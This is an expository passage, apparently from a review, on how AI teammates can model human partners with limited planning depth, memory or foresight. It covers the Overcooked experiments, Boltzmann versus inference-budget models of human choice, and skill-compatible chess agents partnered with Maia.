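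Other settings can make the expert give up sooner. If rewards lose 10% of their value for each step of delay, the threshold for $p$ rises from about 0.3% to about 0.8%. Tree search estimates values partly from random play, which rarely crosses five fire tiles in a straight line, so it may undervalue the path. The reported lesson from a single move therefore depends on choices the designer must make before knowing anything about the partner.

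Part of the difficulty comes from using tallies, which can only dilute the expert's starting belief about planning depth. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities, multiplies the belief in each depth by the probability that a planner of that depth would have made the observed move. A flawless 20-step planner would never turn back on the first fire tile, so under Bayes' rule one retreat would rule out that depth even if the expert had started 99% sure of it.

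People make mistakes, so an AI should not take one bad move as proof that its human partner is unskilled. Suppose planners of either depth make the wrong choice one time in ten, and the expert starts with $p$ at 50%. Under Bayes' rule, $p$ falls to 10% after one retreat, about 1.2% after two and about 0.14% after three. The expert would then stop, having lost 6 points.

If the expert plans to stop after one failure, stepping into the fire leads to 1490 points with probability $p$ and otherwise loses 2 points, so trying it once is worthwhile when $p$ is above about 0.13%. The ordinary expert loses 20 points because it repeats the attempt without learning from the failures.

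### Seeing a reward is different from moving towards it

Reducing the weight of rewards that a partner cannot see is a poor substitute for predicting the partner's moves. If the expert is certain that its partner searches two steps ahead, it counts every reward beyond the second step as zero, even when choosing its own moves. The expert then plans exactly as a novice would, which matches the scores. In Narrow Tunnel, the aware expert and the novice score 4, the same as two novices. In Wall of Fire, they score what two novices would, minus the 2 points the expert lost finding out.

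An expert can also harm the team by planning like a novice. Suppose the expert must choose between two paths, and the novice moves next. The left path gives 10 points at the second step and an unavoidable loss of 100 at the third. The right path gives 5 points at the second step and nothing afterwards. An expert that ignores everything beyond the novice's view misses the loss and goes left, while one that predicts the novice's moves but judges the results with its own full search goes right.

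Better prediction would not help the expert win the coins in Wall of Fire, because the players alternate moves and a novice that always turns back will undo each step into the fire. The best score such a team can reach is 0. The aware expert avoids most of the harm, but its longer search still gains the team nothing, because the game gives the expert no way to show the novice what lies beyond the wall.

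### Predicting a partner's moves in checkers

The follow-up, *Decentralized Inference via Capability Type Structures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, replaces the reduced rewards with predictions of the partner's moves. The expert repeatedly draws a search depth from its current beliefs and simulates how a partner with that depth would choose. It still judges its own moves with its deepest search. The follow-up also drops the tallies. The basic version revises beliefs with Bayes' rule. A softer version, for games in which the players' estimates are noisy, adds up how much value a planner of a given depth would expect to lose by making each observed move, and treats depths with high totals as less likely.

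The scores in Wall of Fire and Narrow Tunnel did not change. A harder test used cooperative checkers, in which an expert and a novice take turns moving the pieces of one side. They searched to different depths, chosen from 2, 4, 6 and 8. Teams with an aware expert played 960 games against teams with the same two depths but an ordinary expert. The aware teams won more games than they lost, by a margin of 3.3% of the games. Chance could easily produce a lead this small, since the standard error for 960 games without draws is about 3.2 percentage points.

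Another set of games compared several ways for the expert to treat its partner. Each team played against a single opponent that searched as deeply as either the team's novice or its expert. The scores are wins minus losses as a percentage of games, with 600 games against each type of opponent.

| What the expert assumed about the novice | Against a novice | Against an expert | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
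| Its true search depth | 25.3 | −14.5 | 5.4 |
| A depth estimated from its moves | 26.0 | −21.2 | 2.4 |
| Any depth, all equally likely throughout | 19.0 | −18.3 | 0.3 |
| That it would make the worst moves for the team | 15.2 | −17.8 | −1.3 |
| That it would choose as the expert would | 12.8 | −17.7 | −2.4 |

Against the weaker opponent, the team's lead was roughly twice as large when the expert estimated the novice's planning depth as when it ignored the mismatch. The 13-point difference is larger than chance would usually produce. An expert that allowed for every possible depth but learned nothing during the game got almost half of that benefit.

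Against the stronger opponent, the expert that estimated its partner's depth did slightly worse than the one that ignored it. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the paper gives a plausible reason. The expert mispredicts its partner early in the game, and a strong opponent may win before the expert's estimate becomes accurate. The expert also starts each game with no memory of the last one. If it had a regular partner and kept its estimate between games, it should, according to the paper, no longer do worse than an expert that knows the true depth.

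### An early test with people

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues used their simplified version of *Overcooked* to test whether modelling people helps an AI work with them. They compared agents trained by self-play, agents trained by playing within a population of three, and agents trained with a model of human players.

To model human play, Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people in five kitchens, keeping between 12 and 17 games for each. They split the recordings in two and trained a neural network on each half to imitate the players' moves, a method called behaviour cloning. They trained the agent with one model and used the other to stand in for an unfamiliar person in simulated tests. In most kitchens, the agent began with self-play and gradually moved on to the human model. Agents that started with a competent human model tended to let it do the cooking and never learned to play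 well themselves.

In simulation, the self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the stand-in. The agent trained with the human model did much better with the stand-in, even though that model was built from different recordings.

In the test with real people, 60 participants recruited online each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Over all the kitchens, the type of agent had a statistically significant effect on the score (F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < 0.01), and that agent scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained one (p < 0.01). In some kitchens, it also did better with people than people had done with each other.

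These figures leave out 41 rounds that Carroll and colleagues removed after inspecting the data. In some, the participant did nothing or the round was too short. In many others, participants mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see where it would fail. With those rounds included, the advantage over the population-trained agent remained significant, but the advantage over the self-play agent fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

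The result supports modelling people, but it gives little direct evidence about limited planning. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited beside it while the person filled the bottom one. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it kept going one way round and colliding with people until they gave way. Both problems came from mismatched conventions rather than limited foresight. The imitation model copied whatever people did, whether the cause was habit, slow movement or a short planning horizon, so the experiment cannot separate these causes.

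Carroll and colleagues also found that an inaccurate human model can make a team perform worse. In two kitchens, they tested a planner that computed its best response to one of two human models. It did well when its partner was the model it had planned with. When its partner was the other model, the pair often got stuck repeating the same moves for the rest of the round and scored little or nothing. The planner always chose its best move and the models always chose their most likely one, so nothing broke the loop. In two other kitchens, the agent trained with the human model did less well with real people, which Carroll and colleagues also attribute to poor human models.

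Real participants also learned during a round. When a self-play agent always carried soup along the same route, some people noticed and kept out of the way. The stand-in could not adapt like this, which may be why self-play agents were at less of a disadvantage with people than in simulation. An AI that treats a person's limits as fixed will miss this learning.

Another possible explanation is that the human model acted more randomly than a trained agent, which exposed its training partner to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because population training should also make an agent more robust, yet it did not solve the problem. But their population had only three agents, and Strouse, McKee and colleagues later trained agents without recordings of people in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). A later section compares that approach with modelling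 human limits.

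## Modelling a limited planner

A model that only copies people's moves, like the imitation model in Carroll and colleagues' *Overcooked* experiment, cannot distinguish a short planning horizon from a habit or a slip. Other models include an assumption about the source of errors. In one, people know how good each option is but choose with some random noise. In another, people stop searching before they find the best option. These two models predict errors on different problems, and an AI partner that relies on the wrong one can also misjudge what the person wants.

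### Errors as random noise

In the Boltzmann model, better actions are more likely and errors are random:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward expected from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and playing well afterwards. The number $\beta$ sets how consistently the person picks the better action. When $\beta$ is zero, every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows, the person gets closer to always choosing the best one. If one action is worth 2 points and another is worth 1, a person with a $\beta$ of 1 picks the better action 73% of the time, and one with a $\beta$ of 3 picks it 95% of the time. The person makes a mistake less often when it would lose more reward. With $\beta$ at 1, widening the gap between the two actions from 1 point to 4 raises the 73% to 98%.

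Researchers who infer people's goals from their choices still treat this as the standard model, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). They usually keep $\beta$ fixed, which treats people's errors as uniform noise with no systematic bias.

The formula can also describe a person with limited resources. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) uses a model in which the person starts from a habit, which gives each action a probability, and incurs a penalty for departing from it. The person then picks the probabilities that maximise expected reward minus this penalty. If the habit gives every action the same probability, the result is the Boltzmann formula, and a low $\beta$ means a large penalty for departing from the habit.

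The Boltzmann model's formula uses the true value of each action. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to estimate every action's value perfectly, so the model does not capture bounded rationality. For example, a forced win in two moves has the same value in chess as a forced win in eight. If the alternatives are equally good in the two positions, the model predicts that a player will find both wins equally often.

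### Errors as an unfinished search

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, make the same objection: the model takes no account of the work needed to find out what an action is worth. Their alternative treats a person's inference budget as a hidden quantity. The budget might be the number of steps that the person searches ahead or the number of positions that the person examines. The probability that person $i$ takes action $a$ is

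$$P_i(a \mid s) = \sum_k p_i(k)\,\pi_k(a \mid s)$$

where $p_i(k)$ is the probability that the person has budget $k$ on this move, and $\pi_k(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a planner stopped at budget $k$ would take the action. Suppose a player searches one step ahead on 40% of moves and three steps ahead on the rest. If only the three-step search finds a certain move, the player makes that move 60% of the time. The budget can change from one move to the next, so the model does not assign each person a single depth. Researchers can also fit the budgets together with unknown rewards, by looking for the combination that makes the observed actions most probable.

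Fitting the model requires a prediction for every possible budget, which could take a lot of computing. Anytime algorithms reduce this work because they improve their answer step by step and can stop at any point with a usable one, so a single long search also produces the results of all the shorter ones. For example, one search that records its preferred move after each position can give predictions for every budget from 1 to 100 positions by examining 100 positions, whereas separate searches would examine 5,050 in total.

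An observer can use the recorded moves to see which budgets fit a choice and so narrow down the budget, much as Jin and colleagues' expert program narrows down its partner's search depth. Suppose a person always searches to the same depth and makes no random errors. If they miss a prize six steps away and then find one three steps away, their search depth is three, four or five.

### A near prize and a distant one

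Suppose a person must choose between 2 points one step away and 10 points six steps away. A planner that looks only three steps ahead and treats anything further away as worthless compares 2 with 0 and always takes the 2. It does the same when the 10 points are five or four steps away, but when they are three steps away, it always takes them.

A Boltzmann chooser who gives later rewards full weight compares 2 with 10 at every distance. If $\beta$ is 0.25, this person has an 88% chance of taking the 10, whether it is six steps away or two. Raising or lowering $\beta$ cannot make the person prefer the 2, because the model never gives the worse option more than an even chance. Jacob and colleagues mention more elaborate versions where $\beta$ depends on the situation, but these also cannot reproduce someone who always takes the 2.

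Suppose a person makes ten choices when the reward of 10 is six steps away and takes the reward of 2 each time, then makes ten more when the 10 is three steps away and takes the 10 each time. The best-fitting Boltzmann model has a $\beta$ of zero, so it treats each choice as random even though the behaviour follows a clear pattern. A model that plans three steps ahead and errs one time in ten makes the twenty choices about 127,000 times as probable as the Boltzmann model does.

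Some of Jacob and colleagues' tests combine the two accounts. The planner searches to a limited depth, then applies the Boltzmann formula to the values it has found. With a depth of three and $\beta = 1$, this planner takes the 2 about 88% of the time when the 10 is out of range and almost never when the 10 is in range.

### Impatience or shallow search

An impatient person can make the same choices as a shallow planner, so the sudden switch at three steps is not conclusive evidence of shallow planning. The impatient person might see every prize but value a reward half as much with each extra step of waiting.

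| Steps to the 10 | Its worth to the impatient person | Impatient person takes | Depth-three planner takes | Chance that the Boltzmann chooser takes the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.31 | the 2 | the 2 | 88% |
| 5 | 0.63 | the 2 | the 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 1.25 | the 2 | the 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 2.5 | the 10 | the 10 | 88% |
| 2 | 5 | the 10 | the 10 | 88% |

An experimenter could tell these two people apart by raising the distant prize to 100 points. At six steps, it would be worth about 3.1 points to the impatient person, who would now go for it. The depth-three planner would still take the 2 points.

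This test fails if the person gives full weight to the next three steps and none to anything later. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) calls this preference constant horizon discounting and gives fixed-depth search in game-playing programs as a common example. A person with this preference will make the same choices in every such puzzle as someone who cannot search beyond three steps. The preference is odd because the person's plans change even though they have learned nothing new. For example, a prize four steps away counts for nothing until the person moves one step closer, when it counts in full.

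An AI could tell a shallow planner from a person who doesn't care about the distant prize by pointing the prize out. The shallow planner would be glad to know about it, and the other person would ignore it. Without such a test, an AI may mistake limited planning for a different goal, or make the opposite error and keep steering people towards rewards they don't want.

Researchers face this ambiguity when they fit planning horizons to social behaviour. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015) uses a trust game, in which an investor repeatedly decides how much money to entrust to a partner, who decides how much to return. Simulated partners with a horizon of two exploited the investor too early and built less trust than those with a horizon of seven. The paper interprets the short horizon as a sign of cognitive limitations or impulsive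 behaviour, but the fitted horizon alone does not distinguish between them.

The problem also affects attempts to infer what people want. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) compares two assumptions about how a person weighs later rewards. If the assumptions differ at any delay up to the number of situations in the task, then in some tasks two different sets of rewards produce the same behaviour under the first assumption but different behaviour under the second. An AI that relies on the second assumption when the first is true may conclude that the person has one of two goals when the behaviour fits both equally well.

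### Routes, colour descriptions and chess moves

Jacob and colleagues tested the budget model on three tasks. The first was a maze with five exits worth different amounts. They simulated five planners, with planning depths of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, and tried to recover each planner's depth and the values of the exits from the planners' moves. The budget model recovered the depths almost perfectly, while the $\beta$ of the Boltzmann model hardly differed between the planners.

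In the second task, a human speaker saw three colours and described one of them so that a human listener could pick it out. The data covered 46,994 rounds from 948 games. The budget was the number of steps of reasoning about the other player. A speaker with a low budget uses words literally, while one with a higher budget considers how a listener would interpret them.

The third task was predicting people's chess moves. Jacob and colleagues trained a network on about 6 million moves to make a first guess at the move in each position, then fitted the search budgets on a smaller set of about 75,000 moves. Here the budget was the number of positions in a tree search. They compared their model with one that varied how strongly the search relied on the network's first guess, rather than with the Boltzmann model. Varying that reliance had already predicted human chess well.

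| Task | What the models predicted | Rival model | Budget model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze (simulated planners) | Next step | 20% | 44% |
| Colours (people), grouped by skill | Intended colour | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Colours (people), grouped by difficulty | Intended colour | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Chess (people), grouped by player's rating | Next move | 43.77% | 44.17% |
| Chess (people), grouped by opponent's rating | Next move | 43.84% | 44.17% |
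| Chess (people), grouped by time limit | Next move | 43.61% | 44.15% |

The budget model's large gain came in the maze, the task that suited it best, because the simulated planners followed the same search procedure that the model assumed. The maze also offers four directions at each step, so random guessing should be right about 25% of the time, more often than the rival model was. With real people, the gain in chess was at most about half a percentage point. There was no meaningful gain in the colour game, which left little room for improvement because a model with no reasoning about the other player identified the intended colour 83.3% of the time.

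The estimated budgets are more interesting than the small gains in accuracy. In chess, they were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in games with more time. In the colour game, the weakest players' behaviour matched a model of a purely literal speaker, and the stronger players' behaviour matched a mixture of literal speakers and speakers who considered the listener. A measure of computation should show these patterns, but the evidence is indirect. Nobody observed how many positions the chess players examined, and a stronger player's better first impressions could raise the estimated budget without any extra search.

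### Planning a little, acting and planning again

A person who stops searching early can still act on a partial plan. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models someone who searches for a while, carries out the most promising partial plan, and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. Each search is limited to a certain number of situations, and this limit varies at random. In the main simulations it averaged about 38, and very short and very long searches were rare. The search itself is also slightly random, but the planner follows the resulting plan exactly.

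In one puzzle, a player walks through a maze to collect one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key opens one door and then disappears. A player who wants the blue gem might use their only key on the first door, then find that a second door blocks the gem and that they can't get another key. An observer who assumes that people choose achievable goals would then rule out the blue gem as the player's goal, even though the player was plainly trying to get it.

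The inference method of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues keeps many hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. After each move by the player, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the move and less to the others. It extends a hypothetical plan only when the player reaches the end of it, so it doesn't have to solve the whole puzzle for every possible goal in advance. In the gem puzzle, the method took an average of 0.86 seconds per step, compared with 154 seconds for a standard Boltzmann method.

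The standard method could not solve the gem puzzle within the computation allowed, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also compared their method with a Boltzmann method that received the full set of routes in advance. A quarter of the way through a route, their method identified the right gem 74% of the time and the assisted Boltzmann method 44%. Three quarters of the way through, their method was still at 74%, while the assisted Boltzmann method had reached 80%. The planning model was therefore most useful early on, when a partner's help is worth most. Here too, the simulated players who made mistakes followed the model being tested.

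Two small pilot studies used real people. In one, eight people watched ten routes and judged which gem the player wanted. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the planning model's and at 0.51 with the assisted Boltzmann method's. When a player turned back to fetch a key, people quickly changed their minds about the goal. The Boltzmann method's estimate changed more slowly, because the method treats undoing an earlier step as a fairly likely slip. In the other pilot, five people played the puzzles themselves. Three quarters of the way through, the planning model identified their goal 79% of the time in the gem puzzle and 73% of the time in a puzzle about stacking lettered blocks. These results are encouraging, but the samples are too small to show how well the model fits people in general.

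### Good decisions from a faulty memory

A person can also plan well and still go wrong because their memory is faulty. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model someone who chooses the best action given their beliefs, but whose beliefs come from a memory that decays. In their example, a person looks for a misplaced phone in places where it could not be, though those places make sense given what the person remembers.

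The idea was tested in a T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom shows which arm of the T holds the reward, so the player has to look at the object, remember it and walk to the correct arm. At each step, each memory of having seen the object disappears with probability $\theta$. The player earns more for finishing sooner.

Zhu and colleagues trained a separate player for each of eleven values of $\theta$, and the players learned to work around their limits. The player with perfect memory looked once and went straight to the correct arm. The player with a $\theta$ of 0.4 looked at the object several times before leaving, and the one with 0.7 walked back to check after it had forgotten. The player that forgot immediately guessed an arm without looking. An observer who assumed perfect memory would see no point in the repeated looks or the walk back.

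A program used these players' behaviour to estimate both $\theta$ and each player's current beliefs. Its average error in $\theta$ was 90% lower after 45 steps than after the first. Different limits can produce similar behaviour at first. In one run with a true $\theta$ of 0.4, the program could not initially distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, but it later settled on the right value.

Zhu and colleagues then added an assistant that could remind the player of the object for a small penalty or recommend a move for a larger one. It mostly left players alone when their $\theta$ was 0.3 or less, and gave more reminders and recommendations to moderately forgetful players. When $\theta$ was 0.9 or more, it relied more on recommendations, because those players would forget a reminder at once. An assistant that assumed players made errors at random would have no reason to prefer a reminder to a recommendation.

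All of these players were simulated, and the program knew the rules of the maze and how memory decayed, so it only had to find one number. Real forgetting is more complicated, and Zhu and colleagues say their memory model is probably too simple for realistic agents. The model also covers only memory of the task, and a later section discusses the separate problem of remembering how a partner behaves.

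### Foresight that changes with the situation

The earlier experiments on planning alone suggested that people may look further ahead in some situations than in others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) builds this variation into a method that infers rewards from behaviour. Standard versions of the method assume that people take the whole future into account. Kim and colleagues instead train several artificial planners that share one reward function but add up explicit rewards over different numbers of steps. A separate network then estimates how much weight to give each planner in each situation.

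Each planner in this model also has a learned estimate of what lies beyond its horizon, like the chess beginner who counts pieces, so its depth is not a strict limit on how far it sees. Kim and colleagues prove that, for their method, cutting off the explicit rewards at a fixed step differs mathematically from giving later rewards steadily less weight. The proof does not establish which of the two models a particular person resembles.

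The data came from people in two simulated traffic tasks. In one, 52 participants crossed a road within 30 seconds. In the other, 47 drove along a three-lane highway and tried to overtake every other car. Kim and colleagues kept some traffic scenes out of the training data and used them to test how often each model's most likely action matched the participant's.

| Model | Crossing a road | Highway |
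|---|---|---|
| Standard reward inference, whole future | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varying with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation without any reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

In road crossing, most of the improvement over the standard method came from switching to a fixed depth. Letting the depth vary within an episode added another 3 percentage points there and about 4 on the highway. Plain imitation still predicted individual actions better in both tasks. A simple rule based on the time left before a collision matched imitation on the highway but did badly in road crossing. An AI that only needs to predict a partner's next action in a familiar task may therefore not need to estimate depth. When the models played whole episodes by themselves, the varying-depth model came slightly closer than imitation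 to the participants' success rates.

Kim and colleagues also compared the estimated depths with questionnaire scores. On the highway, the estimated depth rose when another car was close ahead, and rose more in people who scored higher for motor impulsivity, the tendency to act without thinking. The correlation was 0.42 (p = 0.003) after accounting for how well people played. In road crossing, the corresponding correlation was −0.25 and could easily have been chance (p = 0.08).

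The highway result is weaker than its p-value suggests. Training starts from random settings, set by a number called the seed, and different seeds gave different estimates of how much each driver's depth changed near another car. Kim and colleagues put the agreement across seeds at only 0.17 to 0.28, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. They averaged three training runs before calculating the correlation, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If retraining the same model on the same data can change which drivers seem to look further ahead near other cars, an AI teammate should not treat the estimate as a fact about the person. As a better test, Kim and colleagues propose changing people's foresight directly, for example with time pressure, and checking whether the estimates change too.

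### The risk of a wrong model

Every model in this section could be wrong about a particular person, and a detailed model that is wrong might mislead an AI more than a crude one. Milli and Dragan (2019) give an example in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*. People showing a robot what they want may simply do the task, or they may exaggerate to make their goal clear. A robot that assumes they are teaching can learn more when they are. But Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff, it is more robust to assume the person is simply doing the task when the robot may be wrong about the person. In their experiments with human data, the teaching assumption was also sensitive to such errors.

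Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate a human model has to be before an AI can use it to infer rewards. They first show that, in any task with a continuous range of actions, the AI can reach a badly wrong conclusion about what a person wants even when its model is arbitrarily close to the person's behaviour. To prove this, they construct an imaginary person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the AI observes, a pattern that real people are unlikely to show.

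Their second result gives a limit on the damage:

$$E\left[\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\,\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the set of numbers that describe the person's true rewards, and $\tilde\theta$ is the AI's estimate of them. $D$ measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's actual choice probabilities, averaged over the situations the person gets into. The constant $c$ is larger when choices reveal the rewards more precisely. The largest possible average error shrinks as $D$ shrinks.

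The limit holds only if choices respond to rewards in an orderly way. For instance, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem in which this condition fails.

For short-sighted people, the guarantee can also be too loose to use. Hong and colleagues give an upper bound on $D$ for when the AI misjudges how much weight a person gives to later rewards. Suppose there are four possible actions, no reward exceeds 1, and the AI assumes that people keep 99% of a reward's weight for each step of delay when they really keep 90%. The bound is then 720, even though a model that gave all four actions equal probability could never have a $D$ above 1.4.

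The experiments are more reassuring than the formula. Hong and colleagues simulated people in grid worlds who were short-sighted or overconfident about controlling random events, and small errors in the AI's model of these people led to small errors in the rewards it inferred. They also recorded ten people landing a spacecraft in the game *Lunar Lander*, where the AI had to infer the position of the landing pad. People often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The AI's estimate of the pad's position improved as Hong and colleagues changed its human model step by step from near-perfect play to an imitation of these people. This is good evidence that a more accurate human model helps, but weaker evidence for adding a psychological theory, which could make the model less accurate.

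In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with various systematic biases and tried to infer their rewards. Treating these people as rational apart from some noise could give worse results than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the initial guess. A model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did better than the noise model. Adjusting the noise level does not always help. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), fitting $\beta$ to simulated people who misjudged their chances of good outcomes gave about the same results as leaving it at 1.

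Chan and colleagues also found that a limited planner's behaviour can reveal more about their goals than perfect planning would. In their driving example, a far-sighted driver merges and stays in lane whether or not they care about speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the right if they like speed and stays in lane if they don't, so an AI that correctly models the driver as short-sighted can infer the preference from the manoeuvre. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because checking the AI's inferences requires knowing the true rewards, which nobody knows for real people. The result supports modelling limits when the AI assumes roughly the right kind of limit. If it cannot distinguish shallow search from impatience, it cannot determine whether the overtaking driver is short-sighted or simply wants to get ahead now.

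## Choosing moves the human can follow up

Suppose a chess program can make one move for a person who will then finish the game alone. Move A wins 90% of games if every later move is perfect, but only 40% if this person makes the later moves. Move B wins 70% with perfect play and 60% with this person. The program should choose B, although it should choose A if it were going to finish the game itself.

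Many teams fall between these two cases. Suppose the program plays the rest of the game with probability $q$ and the person plays it otherwise. Move A then wins $40 + 50q$ per cent of the time and move B wins $60 + 10q$ per cent, so A is better only when $q$ is above one half.

The human value function is the expected outcome if the human plays on from a given situation, making their usual mistakes. For example, it might give 40% after move A and 60% after move B, while an ordinary chess engine, which assumes nearly perfect play, gives 90% and 70%. A strong agent is skill-compatible if its actions leave a weaker partner in situations that partner can handle.

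### Strong engines with weak partners

Hamade and colleagues proposed skill-compatibility as a goal, meaning that if a much weaker player took over at any moment, that player should be able to carry on and still do well. Both of their chess games include such interruptions, since the weak partner makes about half of the moves in the tag team and completes every move in hand and brain.

The weak partner was Maia, a neural network that imitates people's moves. This version imitated players rated about 1100 on the website Lichess, roughly the 20th percentile. The standard strong partner was Leela, an open-source engine that plays better than any human. Hamade and colleagues built three agents to take Leela's place:

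- The tree-search agent explores future moves using only Maia's predictions and Maia's estimates of who is winning.
- The look-ahead agent calculates an average chance of winning. In the tag team, it considers its five most promising moves. For each one, it simulates the next two moves in all four combinations of who might make them, one for each side, and has a strong engine judge the results. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves that Maia would probably make with each type of piece, as in the example of the knight and the rook.
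- The trained agent starts as a copy of Leela and learns from 10,000 games between teams that each consist of Leela and Maia.

Each agent then partnered with Maia against a team of Leela and Maia. The scores below are the percentage of games won, counting a draw as half a win, so an even match would give 50. The last column shows the agent's score against Leela in ordinary chess, without partners.

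| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-search agent | 56.5 | 60.0 | 0.5 |
| Look-ahead agent | 66.5 | 56.5 | 14.0 (tag-team version) |
| Trained agent | 55.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 (tag-team version), 4.5 (hand-and-brain version) |
| Maia | 7.5 | 27.5 | 0.0 |

All three agents were better partners for Maia than Leela was, although Leela beat them easily at ordinary chess. The standard error of their team scores was about half a percentage point, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Another table in the paper gives scores of 55.0 and 56.0 for the look-ahead and trained agents in hand and brain, which does not change the conclusion.

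The last row is a control for the possibility that Leela was a bad partner simply because it was much stronger than Maia, in which case any weaker program would have done better. Hamade and colleagues tested this by giving Maia the strong partner's job as well, and the team lost most of its games.

Matching a person's strength is therefore a different goal from being a good partner. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) built a program called Allie to match human strength. Allie learns only from human games and searches longer in positions where people would think longer. In online games against people of widely varying strength, its playing level differed from theirs by 49 rating points on average. With that gap, the stronger side's expected score is about 57%, so Allie is a well-matched opponent. The Maia control suggests that such a program could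 still be a poor choice for the stronger partner in a team.

### Helping a partner or tricking an opponent

Hamade and colleagues also measured how much each move reduced the team's chance of winning. In the tag-team games, the look-ahead agent lost an average of 1.37 percentage points per move, about 0.2 more than Leela's 1.16. But its weak partner, a Maia, lost 3.37 points per move, about 0.8 less than the 4.21 lost by the Maia on Leela's team.

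Much of this difference came from the look-ahead agent setting problems that the other team's weak player, Maia, was likely to get wrong. When Hamade and colleagues limited the agent to setting such traps, it scored 62.5%. A version that only tried to help its own partner scored 57.0%. Most human-AI teams have no weak opponent to trick, so the second figure is a better guide to what they could gain.

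In hand and brain, only the look-ahead agent improved its hand's moves on average, and by just 0.3 percentage points. The tree-search agent had the best score but made its own hand play slightly worse. When it steered Maia towards a different type of piece, the opponents lost an average of 4.8 points on their next move, compared with 3.8 when Leela did the same.

Agreeing with the weak partner is not enough either. The tree-search and trained agents were more likely than Leela to name the piece Maia would have moved anyway. Hamade and colleagues therefore let Maia choose its moves without a brain, which amounts to perfect agreement. Maia alone scored 40% against Leela and Maia playing together. A strong brain sometimes pushes a weak hand into a bad move, but its corrections more than make up for this.

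### Partners the agents had not prepared for

The agents had an unusual advantage because they played with the same program they had been built for. Hamade and colleagues also tested them with other partners. Agents built for a Maia rated 1900 all beat Leela when they played with the weaker Maia. When agents built for the weaker Maia played with the stronger one, half of the combinations failed, and the trained agent's score in hand and brain fell to 37.5%. This may be because agents built for weak players take bigger risks to set traps, which stronger players avoid.

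In a more realistic test, the weak players were 23 versions of Maia that each imitated one particular person. The look-ahead agent used the general Maia model closest to that person's rating. Its median score was 53.3%, well below the 66.5% it reached with an exact model, but it beat Leela by a statistically significant margin with 18 of the 23 partners. When the weak partner was a different kind of engine, set to play at Maia's level, the look-ahead and trained agents both scored 44%. An agent therefore needs to know what kind of mistakes its partner makes as well as how many.

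No person played in any of these games. Maia reproduces many human moves, but it never gets tired, loses trust in a partner or changes how it plays after seeing what the partner does. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), people played hand and brain with an AI teammate and won 13 of 21 games, but 21 games are too few to show which kind of teammate is best.

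### Using the human value function to choose a move

In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) used the human value function directly and tested the result with people. Their AI assistant watches someone play chess and can occasionally replace the person's move with its own.

Let $V^H(s)$ be the human value function in position $s$, and let $Q^H(s,a)$ be the expected outcome if the next move is $a$ and the person plays on alone. If $\pi_H(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the person would choose $a$, then

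$$V^H(s) = \sum_a \pi_H(a \mid s)\, Q^H(s,a)$$

and the gain from imposing $a$ is

$$\Delta(s,a) = Q^H(s,a) - V^H(s)$$

Suppose the person in the opening example would play move B half the time and otherwise a third move, with which they win 50% of the time. Without help, they win 55% of the time. Imposing B raises that by 5 percentage points, while imposing A, the engine's top-ranked move, lowers it by 15. Because $V^H$ is an average over moves, imposing the best move for this person never does worse than leaving them alone, if the estimates are right.

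If the assistant can act only once, it should choose the move with the highest $Q^H$, because $Q^H$ assumes that the person makes all the later moves, and in this case they will. The best time to act is when the gain is largest, but during a game the assistant doesn't know whether a better opportunity will come, so it has to weigh the gain available now against the chance of a larger one later.

The rule is only approximate when the assistant can act several times, because $Q^H$ assumes that no more help is coming. If the assistant could step in again at the one difficult moment after move A, A would be worth more than 40%. An exact solution has to work out the move values and the timing of the assistant's help together, because the value of a move now depends on when the assistant will act later, which depends on the values of later moves. Narayanan and colleagues keep using $Q^H$ and have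 the assistant act whenever the gain exceeds a threshold. This should work well when the assistant acts rarely, because the person still makes most of the moves.

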